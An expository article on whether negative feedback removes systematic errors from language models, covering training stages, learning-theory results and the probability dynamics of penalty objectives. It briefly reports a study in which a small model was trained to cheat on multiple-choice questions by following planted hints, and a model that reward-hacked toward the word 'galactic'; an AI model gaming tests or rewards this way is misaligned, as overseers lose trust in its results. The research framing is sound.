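# Whether explicit negative feedback can remove specific systematic errors from trained models

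## Negative feedback, systematic errors and what counts as removal

A language model is a computer program that generates text by estimating, again and again, which piece of text is likely to come next. Such models make mistakes, and some of the mistakes recur: the same false claim, the same faulty step in a type of sum, the same pet phrase. One remedy is negative feedback, meaning any signal that an output was wrong or unwanted, with or without a better output beside it. Users give it when they press a thumbs-down button or type "no, that's wrong", and developers build it into training. Whether it gets rid of the mistake is harder to settle than it may seem, because an error can disappear from the prompts on which someone corrected it and carry on elsewhere. (Linguists have a long-running dispute of the same kind about correcting children.)

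### How a language model learns

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody marks anything as wrong at this stage. Pre-training discourages errors only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and raising the probability of the correct token lowers the combined probability of the others.

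Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that set held 939,344 prompts, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying texts a model saw in training. The model learns by imitating the responses, and again no example is labelled as bad.

Reinforcement learning introduces explicit negative feedback. The model generates its own answers, which are then scored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the method as rewarding desirable outputs (positive feedback) and penalising undesirable ones (negative feedback). The scores come mainly from human judgments or from programs called verifiers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and developers usually train a second model, the reward model,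 to predict those ratings. For mathematics and code, a verifier can check the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running unit tests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected.

Correction comes late in this sequence. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say in *Olmo 3* that training their 32-billion-parameter model took roughly 56 days. They spent about 47 of those days training the base model on several trillion tokens of text, and about 9 on all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Days are a crude measure of influence, but feedback has to work against patterns the model has already learned from a great deal of text.

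A correction can also go into the prompt, where it changes the model's input but not its weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from training by whether the effect persists. If a user points out that the third step of a calculation divides by the wrong number, the remark affects one attempt, but developers can turn the same correction into training data that affects every later use of the model.

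### What a correction can contain

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 6 and writes "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, total 108". The right total is 102. The model could then receive at least five signals, which differ in how much information they give about the right answer.

| Signal | Example | Positive information |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Wrong." | None, unless only two answers are possible |
| Comparison | "Worse than 103." | Another answer, which is better but may still be wrong |
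| Location | "Wrong at 7 × 6 = 48." | A hint that the step before it is sound |
| Reason | "Wrong because 48 is 8 × 6." | Often a fact or rule that points towards the answer |
| Corrected answer | "It is 102." | The answer itself |

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a right-or-wrong verdict as providing a single bit of information per attempt. It places written feedback, which can locate an error, identify a broken constraint or suggest a fix, between that verdict and a full demonstration. A verdict of "wrong" is more informative when there are fewer possible answers, since it leaves three candidates on a question with four options but nearly all of them on a free-text question.

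Experimenters often combine these signals, which makes results hard to compare. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the weakest condition is the sentence "The answer is wrong!", while the richer ones identify the faulty step and explain how to reach the right answer without revealing it. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes a critique that states the verdict and then gives the true answer (7/25 in the sample). *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), a paper on teaching English, separates the signals more clearly by splitting each comment into an explanation (what is wrong and why) and an edit suggestion (what to do about it). When a study reports that feedback fixed an error, the improvement may come from imitation if the feedback included the answer. The difference between negative feedback and correct examples also matters in theory, since Gold's theorem of 1967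 describes classes of languages that a learner can identify only if it also receives wrong sentences labelled as wrong.

Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of information in a less visible way. The widely used method group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average, so training makes wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely at the same time. If every answer in the group earns the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. Song and colleagues give the chance of this as *p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*, for *N* samples and a success probability *p*. With four samples, the chance is about 16% at an error rate of 40% and 96% at an error rate of 99%, so this kind of feedback is least likely to correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

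### Systematic errors

A systematic error is a mistake that a model makes repeatedly on a recognisable kind of input, whereas a random error appears on one attempt but not the next. According to *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), developers care about the difference because systematic errors share a cause, so one fix can resolve many failures, while random errors have no single cause to fix.

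The distinction has a statistical counterpart. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled models at least 30 times per question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to settle on a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency from one sample to the next. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. A good part of the error on long tasks may therefore not be systematic, and feedback on one specific mistake would do little to reduce that part.

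Other measurements show that errors often repeat. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark of mortgage applications, pairs each question with two different sets of documents. Depending on the model, failure on one version was between 3 and 10.7 times as likely when the model failed the other. The paper concludes from this that most errors reflect false beliefs rather than chance. That conclusion seems premature, because some questions are harder than others, and hard questions would produce the same pattern even if the model were guessing.

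*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a stricter test, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. Wu and Xiao (2026) applied a similar rule in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. They put 761 questions to the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, which got 229 wrong, and on 93 of those all ten new samples repeated the mistake. Repeating a mistake on one question doesn't show that a model errs on a whole kind of input, but here the errors also clustered. The model was wrong on 44% of questions about common words that a document had redefined, and on 15% of questions about words in their usual sense. The cause was missing information. Adding the document's own definition to the prompt raised overall accuracy from 70% to 97%, and marking answers wrong would not have supplied that definition.

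### Form and meaning

Feedback on form depends on how something is said, including its grammar, wording, punctuation and format. Feedback on meaning depends on whether what is said is true, relevant, correct or fair. For example, "The Moon is larger than the Earth" is grammatical but false, so it fails only on meaning. "The Moon are smaller than the Earth" is true but has a grammatical error, so it fails only on form.

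A checker can usually judge an answer's form from the output alone, but to judge its meaning the checker needs something else, such as the facts, the question or a worked solution. Training often rewards both at once. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may want to reward style or length as well as correctness, and that for open-ended tasks they combine several criteria into one number. A low score then doesn't show which criterion the answer failed.

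Some errors involve both form and content. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model that was trained on creative writing against a reward model and ended up using the word "galactic" in almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt. Counting the word checks only form, but the stories had also converged on a single theme. A penalty on "galactic" could therefore eliminate the word and still leave stories about starships that the prompts didn't ask for.

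### Five measures of a correction

The simplest measure is the error rate on the prompts that received feedback. It shows whether the feedback had any effect, but little more, because a model can memorize a handful of prompts. The rate also depends on how success is defined. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compares four methods of inserting a new fact into a model. On one dataset, with the model GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first when success meant that the model rated the new answer above the old one (87%), but last when success meant that each token of the new answer was the model's top choice (31%).

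The error rate on new cases of the same kind is more informative, but how much more depends on how new the cases are. Pohl and colleagues describe a standard test of "generalizability" that only rewords the original question, which makes it a weak test. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) use a stricter one in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* Some of their rewards made small models more grammatical in free generation, but none reliably improved the models' ability to rate a correct sentence above a nearly identical incorrect one. They warn that a model can produce cleaner output without having unlearned an ungrammatical pattern.

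Correcting an error can also lead to substitute errors, which are new or formerly rare mistakes that take its place. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong option, and then tried several ways to remove the cheating. One of them, gradient ascent, trains the model away from its own cheating answers. It cut the cheating rate from 72% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method they tried on that model. But on questions with a hint, the model now gave the right answer only 0.7% of the time, less often than when it was cheating. Milder substitutions also occur with corrections in the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a model that kept repeating a failed command; when a filter banned that exact string, the model produced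 the same command with bits of the error message added to the end. In *Beacon* (2025), a study of models that flatter their users, an instruction against yielding to emotional appeals lowered one model's accuracy from 88% to 79%, and nearly a third of its remaining errors involved tone, a kind of error it had not made before.

Side effects are changes in unrelated behaviour. He et al. measure them by accuracy on questions without a hint, which gradient ascent lowered from 47% to 40%. Researchers who edit facts in models call the absence of such damage "locality".

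Finally, an error can return after further training. Developers usually keep training their models, and later training can undo a correction even when the two are unrelated. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited 1,000 facts into the model Llama 2 and then fine-tuned it on commonsense questions. The success rate of the edits fell from 93% to 50%. The content of the further training makes a large difference, though. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a text that researchers had edited out of a small model stayed hidden through training on background material but came back after a single step of training on the text itself. Return after unrelated training is stronger evidence against removal, because almost any model will learn an error if trained on it directly.

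By these measures, an error is suppressed when it has become rare in the conditions tested but the model can still produce it in others. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example from a small network, where restoring one internal threshold to its earlier value partly brought back a suppressed output. An error is removed when it stays rare on new inputs, in new settings and after further unrelated training. No finite set of tests can prove removal, so a claim of removal is only as strong as the attempts to bring the error back. Substitute errors and side effects are not part of the definition, though they affect whether the correction was worth making.

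### An invented example: "goed"

In this invented example, a model writes "goed" in 40% of the prompts that call for "went", and makes the same kind of error just as often on other irregular verbs ("runned", "buyed"). Its developers penalise "goed" on a set of training prompts.

On those prompts the rate falls to 1%. A report that stopped there would call the error cured.

On new verbs and in new contexts, however, the model still adds "-ed" to irregular verbs 15% of the time, down from 40% originally. The correction partly carried over, but what the model learned was narrower than the rule.

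The developers then read the outputs instead of searching them for "goed", and find "wented" in 10% of the corrected prompts, where it had never occurred before. The true error rate on those prompts is therefore 11%, and about a quarter of the probability that "goed" lost has gone to "wented". The feedback did not discourage this, because it penalized only "goed" and did not specify "went" as the correct form. Where the lost probability goes depends on the mathematics of penalties. A corrected answer would have counted against both wrong forms.

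The model got 98% of regular verbs right before the correction and 93% after it, because it now sometimes writes "walk" where "walked" belongs. That loss may be acceptable given the gain of 25 to 29 points on irregular verbs, unless regular verbs come up more than five or six times as often, in which case the correction has caused more errors than it removed.

Finally, they fine-tune the model on recipes, none of which contains "goed", and run the corrected prompts again. The rate goes back up to 20%, which shows that the error was only suppressed. Even a steady 1% would not have counted as removal, because the rate on new verbs was 15%. Both rates would have to be low and stay low after the recipe fine-tuning. Even then, if "wented" stayed at 10%, the developers could truthfully say that "goed" was gone while the model still got the past tense of "go" wrong at least one time in ten.

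## What learning theory proves about negative examples

A model that writes both "went" and "goed" has learned an overgeneral rule, one that allows wrong forms as well as correct ones. Learning theorists have studied this kind of error since the 1960s. They have proved that for some families of rules, no number of correct examples guarantees that a learner will give up an overgeneral guess, while examples labelled as wrong do guarantee it. The learners in these proofs are idealised and differ from neural networks in ways that matter for the result.

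### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold set out the basic model in a 1967 paper, "Language Identification in the Limit". In this model, a language is any set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The learner knows a class of possible languages, one of which is the target, and receives an endless sequence of data about the target, one item at a time. After each item it guesses a language. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, although it may be unable to tell that it has reached that point. A class is identifiable if a single learner succeeds for every language in it, whatever order the data arrive in.

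Gold compared two kinds of data. A text contains every string in the target language at least once, and no other strings. An informant contains strings from both inside and outside the language, each labeled by whether it belongs.

Under Gold's Theorem I.8, no learner can identify a class of languages from texts if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Gold proved this for learners that are computer programs and that name a language by giving a program to list its strings. The result holds even if a computable rule fixes the order of the text. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a simpler version that covers every learner, computable or not. This version requires only that the class contain an infinite chain of languages, each containing the previous one plus at least one more string, and a language that combines them all.

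With an informant, by contrast, every countable class (one whose languages fit into a numbered list) is identifiable. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the modern statement of this theorem. The learner goes down the list and guesses the first language that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong language listed before the target disagrees with it about at least one string, and the learner rejects that language when the string eventually appears with its label. Learners that have to be computer programs can identify somewhat fewer classes.

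### A guess that is too large

Let L₁ = {a}, L₂ = {a, aa}, L₃ = {a, aa, aaa} and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of one or more a's. This class does not include every finite language, so Theorem I.8 does not strictly apply, but Johnson's version does.

A learner that always guesses the smallest language containing every string it has seen gets every finite language right, but if the target is L∞, it never stops changing its guess. A learner that guesses L∞ from the start fails on finite languages. If the target is L₅, it sees only a, aa, aaa, aaaa and aaaaa. These strings all belong to L∞ too, so nothing in the text contradicts its guess. A learner that switches to L∞ after seeing 1,000 different strings also fails, because it makes the switch even when the target is L₁₀₀₀.

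The same strategy works against any learner. Suppose a learner can identify every finite language in the chain. An adversary shows it strings from L₁ until it guesses L₁, then strings from L₂ until it guesses L₂, and so on up the chain. Together these strings form a valid text for L∞, on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

Suppose the bold learner now has an informant and receives the string aaaaaa with the label "not in the language". This one negative example refutes its guess of L∞, which contains the string, and also rules out L₆, L₇ and everything above them. Five candidates remain. If the learner now guesses the smallest one that fits, it will settle on L₅ as soon as it has seen the positive example aaaaa.

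That single label also ruled out every string longer than aaaaaa, because each language in the class is an unbroken run of strings starting from a. If the class also included languages with gaps, such as the one containing every string except aaaaaa, the same label would not settle whether aaaaaaa was wrong. How far a correction generalizes depends on which hypotheses are available to the learner. Penalizing "goed" doesn't teach a learner that "runned" is wrong unless the learner already treats the two as products of one rule.

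Correct examples alone are sometimes enough. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a class of languages is identifiable from text exactly when each language has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its own strings that no smaller language in the class contains in full. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of strings of a's fits inside some Lₙ. But every class with finitely many languages meets this condition, because a tell-tale needs only one distinguishing string for each smaller language.

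### Learning from queries and counterexamples

Unlike Gold's learner, which passively receives data, the learner in Angluin (1987), *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, asks a teacher questions. Its task is to learn a regular language, which is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one symbol at a time. The learner can ask whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) or propose an automaton for the language (an equivalence query). The teacher answers an equivalence query by either confirming the automaton or returning a string on which it is wrong.

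Suppose the target is L₂. The learner asks about the shortest strings and finds that L₂ contains a and aa but not the empty string. The smallest automaton that fits has two states and accepts every string of one or more a's, so the learner proposes L∞. The teacher answers with a counterexample, say aaa. The proposed automaton reaches the same state after a and aa, but the two strings need different states because adding another a gives a string in L₂ only in the first case. After one more membership query, about aaaa, the learner has a four-state automaton that accepts exactly a and aa.

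Every counterexample exposes at least one such confusion, so each revised automaton has more states than the last. No revision can have more states than the smallest correct automaton, which limits the number of wrong proposals. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016), a tutorial on a slightly later version of the algorithm, gives a running time polynomial in the size of that smallest automaton.

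Counterexamples alone are much weaker than counterexamples combined with membership queries. If the teacher answers only equivalence queries, regular languages are not learnable in polynomial time, according to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*. Angluin's method is therefore powerful partly because the learner can ask its own questions to locate the boundary of the rule. Reinforcement learning supplies something like answers to membership queries, because a verifier labels outputs that the model produced, but the model does not choose those outputs to resolve an uncertainty. Training has no counterpart to the equivalence query, because no finite set of tests can certify that a model is free of an error.

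### Generating without identifying

A chatbot has to produce valid sentences, but it doesn't have to identify the set of all valid sentences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan formalized this weaker requirement in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). The learner still sees only correct strings. At each step it outputs a string and gets no feedback on it. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are new and belong to the target language. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages.

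One of their examples uses arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, some running upwards only and some in both directions. No learner can identify the target progression from correct examples alone. But a learner that has seen 7 and 10 can safely output 13, 16 and 19, because every progression that contains 7 and 10 also contains those three.

For other classes, Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a subtler method. They call a language critical if it fits the data so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also fits. At step *t*, the learner considers the first *t* languages and generates from the last critical one. After finitely many steps, the target language becomes critical and stays critical. The last critical language is then either the target or a subset of it, so the strings the learner generates are valid.

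A learner can eventually stop making errors without ever seeing one labelled, but it may end up generating from an ever smaller part of the target. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier theoretical work, including *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), found that negative examples help a generator cover a broad range of responses without errors. A lower error rate after a correction can therefore mean either that the model has learned to tell valid outputs from errors or that it now produces only a small set of safe outputs.

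### Detecting hallucinations

Karbasi and colleagues asked whether a separate program, the detector, could tell if a model produces errors. They write K for the set of true statements and G for the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector can check whether a particular statement is in G, and it receives an endless list of statements from K. It succeeds if its verdict is always correct from some step onwards.

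The first theorem is that a model's errors can be detected from correct examples for a class of languages exactly when the target language K can be identified from them. A program that can identify K can check each of the model's outputs against K. Conversely, a detector can be used to identify K by giving it each candidate language as though that were the model's output. The detector rejects candidates that contain something false, the examples eliminate candidates that lack something true, and the first remaining candidate on the list is K.

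The strings of a's show what this rules out. Take a model that produces every such string. If the truth is L∞ the model is faultless, and if the truth is L₅ nearly everything it produces is false, but no detector can be sure of eventually getting both cases right from correct examples. (The paper's own illustration, a class made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on, is a slip. That class is identifiable, because a learner can simply guess the smallest number it has seen. The theorem does not depend on it.)

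Detection becomes possible for every countable class when the data include labelled errors. The proof uses a detector that receives correctly labelled statements, both true and false, and checks whether the model produces any of those labelled false. This works because every statement eventually appears in the data, but it gives no information about false statements that have yet to appear.

Karbasi and colleagues present this result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that claim seems too strong. Their detector does not change the model and never has to generalise, whereas removing an error requires changing the model so that it is also correct on unlabelled inputs.

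### From the theorems to gradient training

The theorems establish that correct examples sometimes lack the information needed to reject an overgeneral guess, and that labelled errors supply it. They do not show that gradient training will use that information.

The impossibility results apply to neural networks because, as Johnson stresses, they hold for every learner, whatever its biases or memory limits. But they concern whether learning can be guaranteed under the worst possible order of examples, and ordinary text is not arranged to mislead. A model trained on text where "went" is common and "goed" almost never appears can learn to avoid "goed" without anyone marking it as wrong. Johnson similarly argues that the environments that defeat a learner in the proof may never occur in a child's normal life. Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold when examples are drawn at random,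 so random sampling alone does not remove the difficulty. Presumably, a learner can infer something from a string's absence only if it has some estimate of how often the string should appear.

The positive results with labelled examples assume that the labels are right. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy negative examples as an open question, but a small case shows that one mistaken label can make detection impossible. Suppose a model produces exactly the strings in L₅, and aaaaa is labelled "wrong". Either the true language is L₄ and the model hallucinates, or the true language is L₅ and the label is mistaken. If each string has a single label and one label may be mistaken, the data are identical in the two cases, so no detector can be right in both.

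*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) instead studies false strings mixed into the correct examples. If the learner must be generating correctly by a time that does not depend on the order of the examples, a single false string makes generation impossible for some classes of languages, and any larger finite number rules out no additional classes. The main algorithms in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) discard a candidate language as soon as it conflicts with the data, so one false example could eliminate the true language. The paper gives separate guarantees for noisy data, which weaken as the noise increases.

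Li, Jiang and their co-authors studied a less informative signal, pairs of examples in which exactly one is valid but the learner isn't told which. On clean data, a learner can identify fewer classes of languages from such pairs than from correct examples alone, but pairs can work better when the data contains mistakes. One example is the class in which each language contains every string but one. If a text may include one false string, a list of all strings could come from any language in the class, so the learner can't tell which language is correct. In the paired data, the missing string occurs in every correct pair, so the learner can find it despite any finite number of bad pairs. But if the number of bad pairs may grow without limit, even as slowly as log log *n*, any two languages can produce the same data. Li and colleagues note that a comparison of the form "x is better than y",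 as in preference training, is a different signal because it shows which example is better.

These are worst-case results in which an adversary places the mistakes. Random slips by human raters tend to cancel out if several people label the same output, but a misconception that all the raters share does not. Label quality also matters in practice. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors with several kinds of label noise, including labels from a language model and from dissenting annotators. Noisy training labels made the supervised detectors worse, and hurt fine-tuned detectors more than those given only a few labelled examples in the prompt.

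Identification in the limit also sets no deadline, whereas developers stop training after a finite number of labels, which cover a tiny fraction of what the model could write. Johnson shows that almost no class of languages would be identifiable by a fixed deadline, because if two languages overlap, the first *n* examples may all come from the overlap, whatever *n* is. Labels don't prevent this delay. If the target is L₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and an informant works upwards by length, a million correct strings precede the first counterexample. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) makes the same point about generation, using languages that each contain all but finitely many strings. A learner can succeed on every one of them in the limit, yet for any deadline there is a language in which everything it has output so far was an error.

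The assumption furthest from practice is that the learner drops every refuted hypothesis. Gold's learner can consult all past data at each step, so it never returns to a language that an example has contradicted. A network has no list of hypotheses to eliminate. Gradient training adjusts its weights a little at a time, by an amount that depends on the training objective, so a penalty on "goed" will normally leave the word less likely but still possible. The network also keeps no record of its corrections, so later training can undo them, as it did with many of the facts edited into Llama 2.

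## What a penalty does to a model's probabilities

When a penalty makes one word less likely, at least one other word must become more likely. The penalty therefore reduces errors only if enough of the probability it removes goes to correct answers.

### Lowering the probability of one token

For each possible next token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns these logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

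*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The plainest penalty on a wrong token *k* trains the model to lower log *p*ₖ, which equals *z*ₖ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Raising *z*ₖ slightly increases this quantity at a rate of 1 − *p*ₖ, while raising any other logit *z*ⱼ decreases it at a rate of *p*ⱼ. Gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to its rate, in whichever direction lowers log *p*ₖ. With a step size of η:

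- *z*ₖ falls by η(1 − *p*ₖ)
- every other *z*ⱼ rises by η*p*ⱼ

Penalizing a token raises the logits of the other tokens, with larger increases for those that were already likely.

Suppose a model gives one wrong token a probability of 0.60, another wrong token 0.30 and the right token 0.10. With a step size of 1, penalising the first token lowers its logit by 0.40 and raises the other two by 0.30 and 0.10. The new probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The other wrong token gains 0.14 of the 0.16 that the penalised token lost, and the right token gains 0.02. The model's chance of producing a wrong token therefore falls from 90% to 88%.

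Repeating the penalty makes the result worse. After three steps, the penalised token's probability has fallen to 0.07, but the other error's probability has risen to 0.83, and the correct token is slightly less likely than at the start.

If the last two tokens are swapped, so that the right one starts at 0.30 and the other error at 0.10, the right token rises to 0.44 after one step and 0.83 after three. The error rate falls from 70% to 56% and then to 17%. The feedback is the same in both cases, but it works in the second because the right token was already the second most likely.

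### The squeezing effect

When the wrong token is already rare, penalising it can mainly shift probability between the other tokens. Suppose the wrong token has a probability of 0.01, and two other tokens have 0.70 and 0.29. One step moves those two to about 0.78 and 0.22. The penalised token loses only 0.008, but the leading token gains about 0.08, nearly all of it from the other unpenalised token.

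Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the penalised output always loses probability and that the likeliest of the other outputs always gains it. What happens to the rest depends on the distribution. For a small step, the formulas above imply that another token *j* gains only if

*p*ⱼ + *p*ₖ > Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²

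The sum on the right is large when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained models commonly do. In the last example the sum is 0.57, and the token at 0.29 falls well short because its left side is only 0.29 + 0.01 = 0.30. The left side is smaller when the penalised token is rare, so fewer of the alternatives gain probability. In the first example, the correct token rose at first and then fell because it stopped meeting the condition as the penalised token became rarer.

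Squeezing is harmless if the leading token is right. If it is another error, the penalty strengthens that error while removing almost nothing.

Training can't adjust a real network's logits for one prompt alone, because the same weights produce its outputs on every prompt. Ren and Sutherland therefore split the effect of a training step into three factors: the push on the logits, the model's current probabilities, and a measure of how strongly learning from one input changes the output on another. To illustrate the third, they use a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike. Penalties spread in the same way, so the three-token arithmetic describes a local tendency and can't fully predict a network's behavior.

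The effect may matter for many methods. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data), DPO and GRPO among the methods that lower probabilities. It also notes that many such methods reverse the sign of the learning rate, which loses the convergence guarantees of ordinary training.

### Training objectives and the freed probability

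Several training objectives use wrong examples. They differ in how strongly they lower the probability of the wrong output and in what they specify about where that probability goes. The table applies five of these objectives to the first example. Each row shows the result of one step of size 1, except the last, which shows the method's target distribution.

| Objective | Penalised error (was 0.60) | Other error (was 0.30) | Right token (was 0.10) |
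|---|---|---|---|
| Bare penalty | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| DPO, with the right token preferred (β = 1) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Targeted negative training (target) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, which minimises −log(1 − *p*ₖ), in 2020 to stop models from repeating themselves. It moves the logits in the same pattern as the bare penalty but scales every change by *p*ₖ/(1 − *p*ₖ), so the push is strong when the error is common and fades as it becomes rare. In the squeezing example, the multiplier is about 0.01, and the leading token's probability rises only from 0.70 to 0.701. As the table shows, most of the freed probability still goes to whichever token was already most likely.

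Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, point out that the bare penalty and the unlikelihood loss are both minimized when the wrong tokens have zero probability, regardless of how the model distributes the remaining probability. New faults appeared in their experiments even though they combined each loss with ordinary training on the acceptable tokens. The bare penalty made repeated words 17 times as frequent on one dataset and 38 times as frequent on another. Unlikelihood put a stray "??" into 1.1% of outputs on the first dataset and 5.4% on the second.

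An older attempt to give the probability a destination comes from Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*. For each wrong token, their method samples an alternative from the model's own top predictions and trains the model to score the alternative higher:

loss = log(1 + exp(*s*⁻ − *s*⁺))

Here *s*⁻ is the logit of the wrong token and *s*⁺ is the logit of the alternative. This works well if the model's other top predictions are good. But in the first example, the method would pick the other error three times out of four and promote it. Adolphs and colleagues partly address this by repeating the process. After each round, a classifier labels the new model's outputs, and the next round penalises whatever it marks as bad, including any substitute errors it recognises.

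Negative preference optimisation deals with a different weakness of the bare penalty, which is that it never lets up. The logit of the wrong token falls by η(1 − *p*ₖ), so the push is at its strongest when the token has all but disappeared. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the consequences on a benchmark that asks models to forget biographies of fictitious authors. Under the bare penalty, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it began to produce gibberish. Their alternative compares the model with a reference model, a frozen copy from before the correction. If *r* is the wrong answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, then

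loss = (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a positive constant. The gradient is that of the bare penalty multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). This weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes rarer. With β = 1, it is down to 0.18 by the time the answer has a tenth of its original probability. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under the bare penalty. In their experiments the method gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

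The weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, not on how likely the answer is, so an answer that was rare to begin with still receives the full initial penalty. In the squeezing example, the first step of negative preference optimisation gives the same 0.78 and 0.22 as the bare penalty. The method limits the extent of the damage but does not change its direction.

Targeted negative training, the method that Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi propose, specifies the whole new distribution. It takes the old probabilities, sets those of the wrong tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

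*p*_new(*x*) ∝ *p*_old(*x*) if *x* is acceptable, and 0 otherwise

Of all distributions that exclude the wrong tokens, this one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Where the model's output contains no wrong token, the target is the old distribution. The method prevents squeezing. In the second example, the two remaining tokens would end at 0.707 and 0.293, in the same ratio as before.

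Staying close to the old distribution also preserves its other mistakes. In the first example, the target still gives the second error a probability of 0.75. If annotators then flag that error too, the right token gets a probability of 1, whichever error they flag first. Eliminating errors one at a time is practical when there are few plausible alternatives, but much less so for free-form text.

DPO differs from the other four in using a preferred answer as well as a rejected one. Write *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ for the log of each answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is

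loss = −log σ(β[*r*⁺ − *r*⁻])

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For single tokens, the softmax terms cancel when one works out the gradient. The preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls by the same amount, and no other logit moves. In the table, DPO lowers the penalised error exactly as far as the bare penalty does, but the right token ends at 0.20 instead of 0.12. Naming the right answer directs most of the freed probability to it.

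However, the DPO loss depends only on how likely the two answers are relative to each other, not on how likely either one is. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that if a model minimises the loss, it still does so after the probabilities of all the answers in the preference data are scaled down by the same factor and the surplus is distributed in any way among answers outside the data. A model can therefore minimise the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to answers that no rater saw.

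### Likelihood displacement

In 2024, several research groups noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one, though the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Ren and Sutherland studied where the lost probability goes. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected ones. Under DPO, all of these probabilities eventually fell. At each position in the preferred answer, they also recorded the probability of the token the model ranked first. The total log-probability of these top-ranked tokens, however, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger rise than ordinary fine-tuning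 produced for the preferred answers themselves (−130 to −90). Squeezing should have this effect when the rejected answers are unlikely to begin with, as they often are if people or another model wrote them. The top-ranked tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

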